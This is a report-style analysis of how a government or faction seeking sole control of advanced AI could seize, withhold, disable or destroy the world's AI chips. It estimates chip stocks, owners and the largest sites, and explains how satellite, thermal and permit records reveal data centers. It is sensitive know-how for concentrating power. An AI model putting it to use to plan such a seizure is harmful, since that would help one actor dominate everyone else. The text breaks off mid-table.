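# Physical seizure of AI computing power: large data centers and scattered consumer hardware

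## What it would mean to seize computing power

Modern artificial intelligence depends on large numbers of specialized chips, both to build a model and to run it each time it answers a question. People in the field call this computing power "compute". Most chips designed for AI are in large data centers, and the biggest fleets of these belong to the hyperscalers, a handful of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Smaller firms, universities and government agencies have their own clusters. Far more processors, though weaker ones, are in laptops, phones and gaming computers in private homes.

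Suppose a government with its own AI chips wants to be the only party with advanced AI. It could try to seize the chips that companies, other states and private individuals hold. How many could it take, and would the chips it missed still let anyone else do something that matters? The same questions apply to a company or faction with that aim, so this report calls any such actor a "consolidator".

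### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a vast amount of data. Inference is running the finished model. The work involved in both is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s means operations per second.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing advanced AI takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen. Most AI compute still goes to inference, or running models, because so many copies run at once; Amazon's cloud division once put inference at 90% of its workload. A consolidator can stop a rival's training run by breaking up one cluster, but to stop inference it would have to reach every small group of chips that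 can hold a copy.

Because chips differ in speed, computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that first shipped in late 2022. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips by their highest rated speed on numbers of at least eight bits. By that measure, about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100, and the roughly 400,000 Ascend 910B chips that Huawei produced in 2024 equal about 140,000. The world's stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

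Chips doing real work fall short of their rated speed. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) assume that 16 H100s can run at half their rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, the chips would need 7.3 days for a training run of 10^22 FLOP and two years for one of 10^24. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30% in a cost estimate, and at that rate the shorter run would take about twelve days. The loss grows when slow connections leave chips waiting for each other. Inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor reads from its memory, and the H100-equivalent does not account for this. The value of seized hardware therefore depends on its useful compute, the part of its rated speed that a given task can use, so a gaming card may be very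 useful for one task and nearly useless for another.

### Three classes of holding

Computing power falls into three rough classes. Large data centers each hold more than about ten thousand data-center chips. Mid-sized clusters hold from about ten to ten thousand. The third class is consumer hardware, such as gaming graphics cards, laptops and phones.

The boundaries follow physical differences. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. At the lower end, Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues also say they set the line there partly because a lower one would be increasingly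 infeasible to enforce.

Estimates of the share of the world's compute that a consolidator could reach are most reliable for large data centers, less reliable for small to medium clusters, and least reliable for consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their study of detection, and Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its Nvidia counts. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) listed a precise estimate of what consumer cards and small to medium clusters could contribute together as work still to be done.

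### Taking, withholding, disabling and destroying

"Seizure" can mean several things, which call for different tools. A consolidator may take hardware to use it, or may keep others from using it, whether or not the consolidator runs anything itself. These two acts are seizure in the strict sense. In a looser sense, seizure also includes disabling chips, which may be temporary, and destroying them, which is permanent.

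In the United States, eminent domain could be a legal way to seize computing power for use. It is the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest using it to gather chips into supervised sites. The consolidator then has to keep the site running, which requires power, cooling and staff.

*Withholding* computing power can be much simpler, because the chips may stay where they are. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip can cut others off from it, if necessary by unplugging the network or the power. The owner and the user are often different parties. For example, Anthropic is by far the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, so an order to Amazon could deprive Anthropic of compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates both denial of cloud access and export controls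 as deployable now. However, customers can move to a provider in another country, and a cloud company can't cut off hardware on the user's own premises.

*Disabling.* Engineers have proposed chips that need a regularly renewed cryptographic license. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its license expired. Ansari judges that such off-switches still need research and development, and new designs take years to replace the chips already in use. To disable existing hardware, a consolidator would have to use cruder means, such as cutting the power to a building.

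Scher and colleagues want inspectors to oversee and certify the destruction of any AI chip, because a chip reported as scrapped without inspection may still be running.

Using seized chips, withholding them and destroying them look much the same at first to the party that loses them, but the consequences differ for the consolidator. In a hypothetical case where the consolidator holds 40 units of compute and everyone else holds 60, seizing 30 units and using them gives it a lead of 70 to 30, while destroying those 30 gives it a lead of only 40 to 30. Unlike withholding the chips, destroying them also rules out returning them later.

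The draft treaty includes an arrangement that stops short of all four. Large data centers would remain in private hands under inspection, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. Nobody would lose property, but the chips would be in known places where, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. A government that had done this for safety reasons would already have most of what it needed to withhold the computing power.

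### Why compute is easier to control than data or code

Sastry and colleagues give the standard account of why anyone would target hardware. They first argue that compute is important. The compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months after 2010, and developers paid for this because larger training runs reliably produced better models. Sastry and colleagues then name four properties that make compute easier to control than the other inputs to AI.

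Computing power is detectable. An AI supercomputer with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a building, cooling and permits suited to that load. Computing power is also excludable, because a chip that one party is using is not available to another, and whoever possesses it decides who gets access. In contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

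Compute can also be measured, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. No one can do the same for a research team's talent. Finally, compute comes from few suppliers. In early 2024, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors.

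Sastry and colleagues were writing about regulation, and they list the concentration of power among its serious risks. The four properties would help someone trying to seize computing power as much as they would help a regulator. But an owner might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer. Finding a data center also doesn't show whether it does AI work, because most data centers host other computing too.

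The concentration of suppliers has another kind of limit, which matters more for seizure than for regulation. Controlling the suppliers gives control only over chips that haven't been made yet. A consolidator that controlled TSMC's output could keep everyone else's stock of chips from growing, and that stock would become less useful as chips wore out or became outdated, but the consolidator would not gain any of the chips already sold.

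For a gaming PC the four properties hold up unevenly:

- Detectability all but disappears. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive outward sign even at 100 H100-equivalents, where the cooling units look like those on ordinary commercial buildings.
- Excludability turns around. Possession gives the power to exclude, and the possessor is now a private person at home. Sastry and colleagues do not expect any single actor to control most of the inference chips in phones and similar devices.
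- Quantifiability survives for the single card, whose specifications are public, but the total is uncertain.
- Concentrated supply still helps against new cards and does nothing about old ones.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) observe that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than its best data-center chips. They still think an international agreement could exempt gaming cards, in part because recalling those already in private hands would probably be impractical. Sastry and colleagues also advise leaving consumer hardware alone, to protect privacy and limit the concentration of power. Someone trying to seize computing power would not share those concerns, but would face the same practical difficulty in collecting the cards.

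How much this matters depends on whether scattered machines can do serious work. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues called massively decentralized training technically infeasible, but warned that nothing fundamental ruled it out and that consumer and AI hardware might become harder to separate. By mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, start-ups had trained models of about ten billion parameters using processors on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

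### How to add up what a consolidator could seize

Finding hardware and taking it are separate problems. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, stop at detection and leave open what anyone would do next. A satellite may show a rival state's data center in perfect detail without bringing it any closer to seizure. A sum over the three classes keeps the two apart:

*Share seized = the sum, over all classes, of (share of useful compute) × (chance of being found) × (chance of being taken once found).*

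For hardware that the consolidator already owns, both chances are 1. For the rest, each chance is an average over a class, weighted by compute. The shares of useful compute add up to 100% for any one task, but they differ between tasks. The table shows the arithmetic for two tasks, and **every number in it is invented**.

| Class of holding | Chance of being found | Chance of being taken once found | Share of compute useful for training the largest models | Seized | Share of compute useful for running small models | Seized |
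|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | 100% | 90% | 85% | 76.5% | 45% | 40.5% |
| Mid-sized clusters | 50% | 80% | 15% | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| Consumer devices | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0.8% |
| All classes | | | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 47.3% |

The same campaign takes more than four fifths of the compute for one purpose and less than half for the other. Because the factors in each row are multiplied together, one small factor is enough to make that row's contribution small. If the consolidator found every consumer device in the example but could still take only a tenth of them, its total for running small models would rise by 3.2 percentage points.

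Time is one of two factors the calculation leaves out. Owners who see a seizure coming can split up their clusters or hide them, so the draft treaty forbids both and gives governments only 120 days to locate and gather the chips. Scher and colleagues considered starting with the largest sites and working down in stages, but noted that this might give states more opportunity to hide chips.

It also matters who holds the remainder. In the example, the consolidator misses a tenth of the compute in large data centers. That tenth could be a few sites in each of many countries, or it could be the entire fleet of one hostile state with strong reasons to use it, which would be a different political situation.

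People disagree about how much the remaining hardware would matter. Some think seizing the large sites is enough, because whoever has the most compute will have the most capable models and can use them to contain everyone else. Others think scattered hardware would still be a real check, because people who can run capable models on their own machines do not depend on the owner of the data centers. Still others think only rival large clusters are a real check, since nothing smaller can train and run models on the same scale as whoever seized the large sites.

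## Counts of AI chips in data centers and in private hands

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they have sold, and nobody keeps a register of who has them. Researchers can estimate the total in data centers fairly well from company accounts, but they have much less data on laptops and gaming computers. Every quantity in the comparison is nameplate compute, the speed a chip is rated for, which overstates what machines with little memory or slow connections can do.

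### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from data-center computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI starts with that revenue, $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then divides the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price to get the number of chips. It put the 2024 price of the H100 and its successor, the H200, between $25,000 and $32,000. At $28,000 each, $10 billion of revenue means about 357,000 chips. Finally, Epoch AI converts the counts to H100-equivalents.

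Epoch AI uses different methods for the other chipmakers. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon numbers, according to its *AI Chip Sales*, because large Amazon sites establish a minimum count but only indirect evidence supports the central estimate.

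Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one good check on the revenue method. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is nearly right, but it undercounts Blackwell chips, which are each worth about 2.5 H100s, so its estimate in H100-equivalents is low, though only by about 7%. Estimates for a single chip model in a single quarter are less certain, typically with a 90% range from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it.

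Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming graphics cards, which are the largest omission, as well as chips for self-driving cars, Nvidia's unsold inventory and nearly everything sold before 2022. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design, which the ownership data do not cover. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, which inflates the count, but probably only slightly so far because most of the stock is less than two years old.

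### The size of the stock

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled in a year. The figure announced in January 2026 was only 15 million, probably because the Nvidia data then ran only to October.

Not all of those chips were running. A chip counts as sold when the maker books the revenue, and it may then spend weeks or months with a server assembler or in a building that has no power yet. If that delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it is two quarters. This matters to a consolidator because several million H100-equivalents may be in warehouses and on trucks rather than in data centers.

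The stock has since grown considerably. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold per year, the cumulative total would reach about 40 million by the end of September 2026 and about 50 million by the end of the year.

Two rough checks support the September figure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. Multiplying the 16 million sold by the end of September 2025 by 2.6 gives 42 million. The second check uses the electricity supply of 96 AI data centers catalogued by Epoch AI, which can provide 15.1 gigawatts to their computers. The four largest sites average about 1,080 H100-equivalents per megawatt, though single sites range from about 790 to more than 1,300. At that average,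 the 96 sites would hold about 16 million H100-equivalents. In September the catalogue had 86 sites and covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 37 million in operation. The true number may be several million lower, because older chips do less per watt and 96 sites cover more than 86 did. Adding chips in transit still brings the total close to 40 million. The original estimate and both checks are imprecise and share some data, but a true September figure below 30 million or above 50 million would be surprising.

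### Owners

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI calculates that share in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips, and the two measures can differ widely. In the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI data, Google took delivery of about 416,000 chips of one cheaper TPU model, which amounted to only 83,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s.

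Google is the biggest owner of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and that almost 4 million of these are TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had roughly 7 million.

Epoch AI traces Nvidia's chips to these companies by combining three kinds of evidence. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, outside analysts divide that half among named companies, and the companies' own capital spending shows whether the division is plausible. For two smaller owners the evidence is more direct:

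- CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, disclosed that it had 250,000 graphics processors and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI worked out the power used per chip and applied it, with adjustments for newer models, to the capacity that CoreWeave added in 2025. The result is about 520,000 chips, or 852,000 H100-equivalents.
- xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two sites in Memphis, Tennessee.

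Together with the hyperscalers' 71%, these two bring the total with a named owner to between 15 and 16 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million. So a consolidator with authority over seven American companies at the end of 2025 would have had authority over more than three quarters of the world's AI compute.

That share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

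The best-known AI developers are not the main owners of AI chips. OpenAI used perhaps 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's supply. A government that took over OpenAI and Anthropic would acquire many rental contracts but few chips.

### The largest sites

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computers (megawatts) |
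|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,112,000 | 946 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 | under 473 |

The five sites in the table, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest by compute, have a total of 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 11% of a world stock of 40 million. New Carlisle ranks first by power but third by compute because Amazon's chips do less computing per watt. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, ranks fifth by power.

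Figures for single sites can change between editions. An Epoch AI table ranked Meta's Prometheus site fifth in May 2026, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, but the site is not in the newer top five.

The largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled roughly every seven months since. The world's stock has grown almost as fast, so the biggest site still holds only 2 to 3% of the total, much as it did at the end of 2025. Capturing even the five largest sites would leave most of the world's AI compute elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites that together hold 44% of global compute. These are not strictly the 86 largest, because Epoch AI can include only sites it has located through satellite images and permits. Still, a consolidator who wanted half of the world's AI compute would probably need to control around a hundred sites.

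### Countries

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records and domestic production.

An older count by Epoch AI, from May 2025, put China's share higher, at 15%, and the United States' share at about three quarters. It covered known computing clusters, a different and less complete sample than chip shipments.

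Ownership data, a third source on China, show that Chinese companies had legally bought just over 5% of the world's compute by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, were smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Legal and smuggled chips together make up about 9% of the 20 million, which is consistent with the customs figure.

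China's largest sites are also much smaller. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Who tries to consolidate the chips therefore matters a great deal. The American government has 72% of the stock on its soil and legal power over the hyperscalers, which often build abroad and own some of the rest. The Chinese government has about a tenth within its borders. All the European governments together would start with only part of the remaining 18%.

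### The mid-sized remainder

About 3.3 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the total at the end of 2025, fall outside the holdings of the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI and the legal Chinese purchases. This remainder is the least understood part of the data-center stock, partly because Epoch AI calculates it by subtraction, so any error in a large owner's count also affects the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips that had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the remainder.

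According to Epoch AI, the holders of this remainder include smaller AI cloud companies such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, ordinary businesses that want their own hardware, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Nvidia earned 15% of its data-center revenue that year from projects that national governments promote, which it calls "sovereign AI". The customers were mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Private companies appear to own most of these projects.

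Epoch AI thinks the smaller cloud companies may hold most of the remainder. If so, many of them must be very small or outside the West. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined. Those 15 would then have fewer than 852,000 H100-equivalents between them, leaving about 2.5 million elsewhere.

Some of this remainder is in China. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so they fall in this remainder in the sellers' records. They make up a fifth of it at the median estimate and nearly half at the upper end. A government that was trying to track these chips has already lost sight of them once.

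The share of the stock in mid-sized clusters could be smaller or larger than a sixth. A small company may run a large site, and several of CoreWeave's hold more than 70,000 H100-equivalents. Hyperscalers may also keep chips in many modest regional buildings. Nobody has published a breakdown of the world's stock by size of site. Clusters of ten to ten thousand chips might hold between 5% and 25% of data-center compute, though both figures are guesses. The share might be 5% if most of the remainder is in large halls, and 25% if nearly all of it is in small clusters, along with much of China's stock and a little of the hyperscalers'.

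### Computers in private hands

The data-center counts leave out computers in offices and homes. In November 2025, *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues in a Stanford research group, examined how much AI work the United States could move from data centers to machines that people already own. The study, whose purpose was unrelated to seizure, concluded that personal computers could add 30 to 40% to the country's inference capacity.

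The United States has about 70 million AI-capable personal computers, each performing on average 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second. There are about 14 million data-center chips, and each performs about 2,000 trillion of these operations per second.

- Personal computers: 70 million × 150 trillion = 1.05 × 10^22 operations per second
- Data centers: 14 million × 2,000 trillion = 2.8 × 10^22 operations per second
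- Ratio: 1.05 ÷ 2.8 = 37.5%

Put another way, American personal computers would have the nameplate compute of 5.25 million H100s.

Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that there are about 40 million Macs with Apple's own processors in the United States, 20 to 25 million machines with Nvidia's RTX graphics cards, and 10 to 15 million other recent laptops with a small built-in AI accelerator. The Mac figure looks too high because it is 40% (the American share) of all 100 million Macs in use worldwide, including older ones with Intel processors. The RTX figure assumes that Americans own a quarter of the world's 100 million such machines because they buy a quarter of all PCs, but their share may well be higher. The estimates also include computers in workplaces and schools, so not all of this hardware is in private homes.

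The speed of each computer is the input that matters most and has the least support. Dunnmon and colleagues offer 150 trillion operations per second as a central average without deriving it from the mix of machines. If the Macs and ordinary laptops average 40 trillion, roughly what makers advertise for the AI accelerators in recent models, the RTX machines would have to average about 400 trillion to bring the whole fleet to 150 trillion. They would then supply four fifths of the total while making up less than a third of the computers. A consolidator would therefore be looking for some 20 million gaming computers and workstations, not every laptop in the country.

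The calculation also mixes two kinds of speed. The 150 trillion is meant as an effective speed for running language models, whereas the 2,000 trillion for an H100 is its rated peak. Comparing peak with peak would raise the personal computers' share.

**The number of data-center chips.** The 14 million is a forecast of how many AI chips American companies would have, and the calculation treats each as one H100, though many are faster. CoreWeave's fleet averaged 1.6 H100-equivalents per chip at the end of 2025. If that held for all 14 million, the ratio would fall from 37.5% to 23%. Older Google and Amazon chips would raise the ratio, since many are worth much less than one H100. The American share of Epoch AI's 20 million H100-equivalents is 72%, or 14.4 million, so the 14 million is about right as an estimate of what American sites had bought by then, but too high for what was running. With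 12 to 16 million operating worldwide, the American share would be about 9 to 11.5 million, and the ratio would rise to between 46 and 61%.

So 37% was a reasonable middle figure for the end of 2025, with plausible values from about 20% to 60%, but it is already out of date. The table assumes that the American share of the world's data-center compute stays at 72% and that chip sales continue at their recent pace. One column keeps the combined speed of the personal computers at its 2025 level, and the other increases it by 30% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

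| Date | US data centers (million H100-equivalents) | PCs as a share of that, no growth | PCs as a share of that, 30% yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 14 | 37% | 37% |
| September 2026 | 29 | 18% | 22% |
| End of 2026 | 36 | 15% | 19% |
| End of 2027, if the pace holds | 89 | 6% | 10% |

The ratio halves each time the data-center stock doubles, because people do not replace their computers at the same rate. The balance was very different in early 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly data add up to only about 400,000 H100-equivalents sold worldwide between the start of 2022 and March 2023. Even with a tenth of their current nameplate compute, the world's personal computers would have had several times that much.

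### Beyond the United States

The American ratio does not represent the world well, because the United States has nearly three quarters of the data-center compute but only about a quarter of the personal computers. The sources that Dunnmon and colleagues used suggest there are about 100 million RTX machines and 100 million Macs worldwide. Scaling up their count of other AI laptops adds roughly 50 million. At 150 trillion operations per second each, these 250 million machines equal about 19 million H100s. That is nearly the computing power of all AI chips in the world's data centers at the end of 2025, and about half the data-center total for September 2026.

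Personal computers outside the United States would have about 13 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 5.6 million in data centers there at the end of 2025 and perhaps 11 million by September 2026. An American consolidator could control every large site in the United States, and most foreign compute would still be scattered across personal computers.

Dunnmon and colleagues leave out phones, tablets and game consoles. A billion phones rated at 10 trillion operations per second would equal 5 million H100s, about the same as all the American personal computers in the original sum. Several billion smartphones are in use, but many are old or cheap and have no real AI accelerator. Phones could add anywhere from nothing to 20 million H100-equivalents, depending on their average speed, which is very hard to estimate for such varied devices.

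Totals for consumer hardware can therefore differ severalfold even when the arithmetic is correct. Some estimates count only gaming cards, while others include every device with an AI accelerator. Some use the advertised peak speed, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, while others use a discounted speed. Estimates also vary with the region covered, such as the United States or the whole world, and with the year, such as 2023 or 2026. The Stanford figure is presented as an order-of-magnitude estimate, so it is not the precise one that Kryś and colleagues asked for in 2025.

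### Nameplate shares by class

The ranges below are for the whole world in September 2026. They are based on a data-center total of 40 million H100-equivalents, with mid-sized clusters making up 5 to 25% of it. The low figure for consumer hardware is based on 170 million computers, each performing 100 trillion operations per second, and the high figure is based on 250 million at 300 trillion each. The consumer figures exclude phones.

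| Class | Million H100-equivalents | Share of all nameplate compute | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | 30 to 38 | 39 to 78% | Chip sales in 2026 kept growing at the pace of the previous two years |
| Mid-sized clusters | 2 to 10 | 3 to 21% | The size of an owner is some guide to the size of its sites |
| Consumer hardware, without phones | 8 to 38 | 18 to 48% | The average computer performs 100 to 300 trillion operations per second |

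## Satellite images, power use and records as ways of finding AI hardware

Sales figures show how many chips a company bought, but a consolidator also needs to know which buildings they are in. Researchers outside government find those buildings mainly by combining satellite images with permits and news reports, which works well for very large sites. Images help much less with sites that draw under about 10 megawatts, so finding those depends on electricity, sales and customs records, which usually only the country's own government can demand.

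### Visible signs of a large site

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and at a big site the equipment that removes it usually has to stand outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group builds its catalogue of AI data centers, names three features that in combination distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories:

- Cooling equipment stands on the roof or around the building, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
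- Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row beside the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is typically an open gray lot with metal frames and cables, while in China a building often covers it.

These features are visible in satellite images with 50-centimeter pixels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 centimeters. A building as large as a data center but with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

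Construction is easier to see than operation because it changes a large area of land over many months. Images of it can also be used to check company announcements. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, but a satellite image from the same month shows unfinished foundations. Khazna first promised to open the site by September 2025, and later said the first phase would open in December 2026. A consolidator that relied on the original date would have arrived more than a year too early to find any chips.

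Permits fill in much of what images leave out. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Utility records are also useful. Memphis's utility published the locations and capacities of two substations for xAI's Colossus data center. Later images showed a third substation about the size of the one listed at 150 megawatts, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it had the same capacity, and the utility's own announcements support this. Permits can understate what is on a site. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, but the permits covered only 15.

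Thermal images can show whether the equipment visible in ordinary images is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. According to SatVu (2025), heat from the chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site are active. The mine uses 700 megawatts, as Space.com reported in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. That is in the same range as the biggest AI data centers, so the image is no evidence that the method would work on a 10-megawatt site. A more basic problem is that the heat from bitcoin machines looks much like the heat from AI chips.

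The picture was old. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, it came from a satellite whose camera had since failed. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026.

Drones can also carry thermal cameras. On July 31, 2026, a drone flight over Helios, a former bitcoin mine that now supplies the AI cloud company CoreWeave, showed that a data hall was already running. An industry database still listed its start date as November 30. SynMax's *Drone imagery confirms Helios 1 DC01 operational* explains that the conversion reused existing buildings and power lines, which left fewer changes to detect by comparing satellite images over time. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and has an interest in showing that it works, but the example suggests that a search for new construction will miss some sites.

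### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI rarely finds a site by scanning images alone. It usually starts with a company announcement, news story, social media post or someone else's database. For example, a New York Times report led the researchers to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. They searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, then recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also sometimes find sites by accident, as when they noticed nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

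The next step is to estimate how much computing equipment the site can support. If the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI works it out from the cooling equipment:

*Power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat*

*Number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × an allowance for the rest of the computing equipment)*

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, which their model converted into 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, works out to about 212 megawatts. By the second formula, a building with 100 megawatts for computers would hold about 48,000 chips if each chip used 1,200 watts and Epoch AI's usual allowance of 1.74 applied.

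Most estimates are less exact than the one for Omaha. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers. A consolidator could tolerate such errors if it used the estimates only to decide which sites to visit first, because it could count the chips on arrival.

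### How much of the world's compute is on the map

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the catalogue with 13 sites, all in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 these sites held an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, the catalogue covered 46% of the compute in operation, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because less compute is in operation than has been delivered. The compute in the catalogue grew roughly sixfold in a year, from under 3 million H100-equivalents to about 16 million. Some of that growth came from known sites expanding, and much of the rest came from looking in more places.

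Koopmanschap and Barten still cite the 15% figure in their July 2026 study of detection, noting that Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities. Both the 15% and the 46% should be read as lower bounds on how much can be found, because they reflect the effort and scope of one research group. Epoch AI mostly limits itself to sites that began operating in 2024 or later, looks hardest in the United States and gives priority to the largest sites, so many of the missing ones may be easy to find. A government with its own satellites and more analysts could presumably map much more. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, and photographing all US land once at that price would cost about $140 million.

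Some large sites would still be hard to identify. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. About 20,000 Trainium2 chips equal 13,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Until then, a searcher would have to recognize the building by its resemblance to other Amazon sites or learn about it from records.

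Ownership data, which cover more than three quarters of the world's AI compute, can also narrow the search, since a government with authority over a company can ask for its addresses. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would still have no known owner after further work, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is not very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents is about the size of Colossus 2.

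### Detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, which differ tenfold from one row of the table to the next. The power figures assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling visible from outside | Ordinary places with similar cooling or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers, beside a building of about 2,000 square meters | Factories, smelters, paper mills, bitcoin mines, large hospital campuses |
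| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
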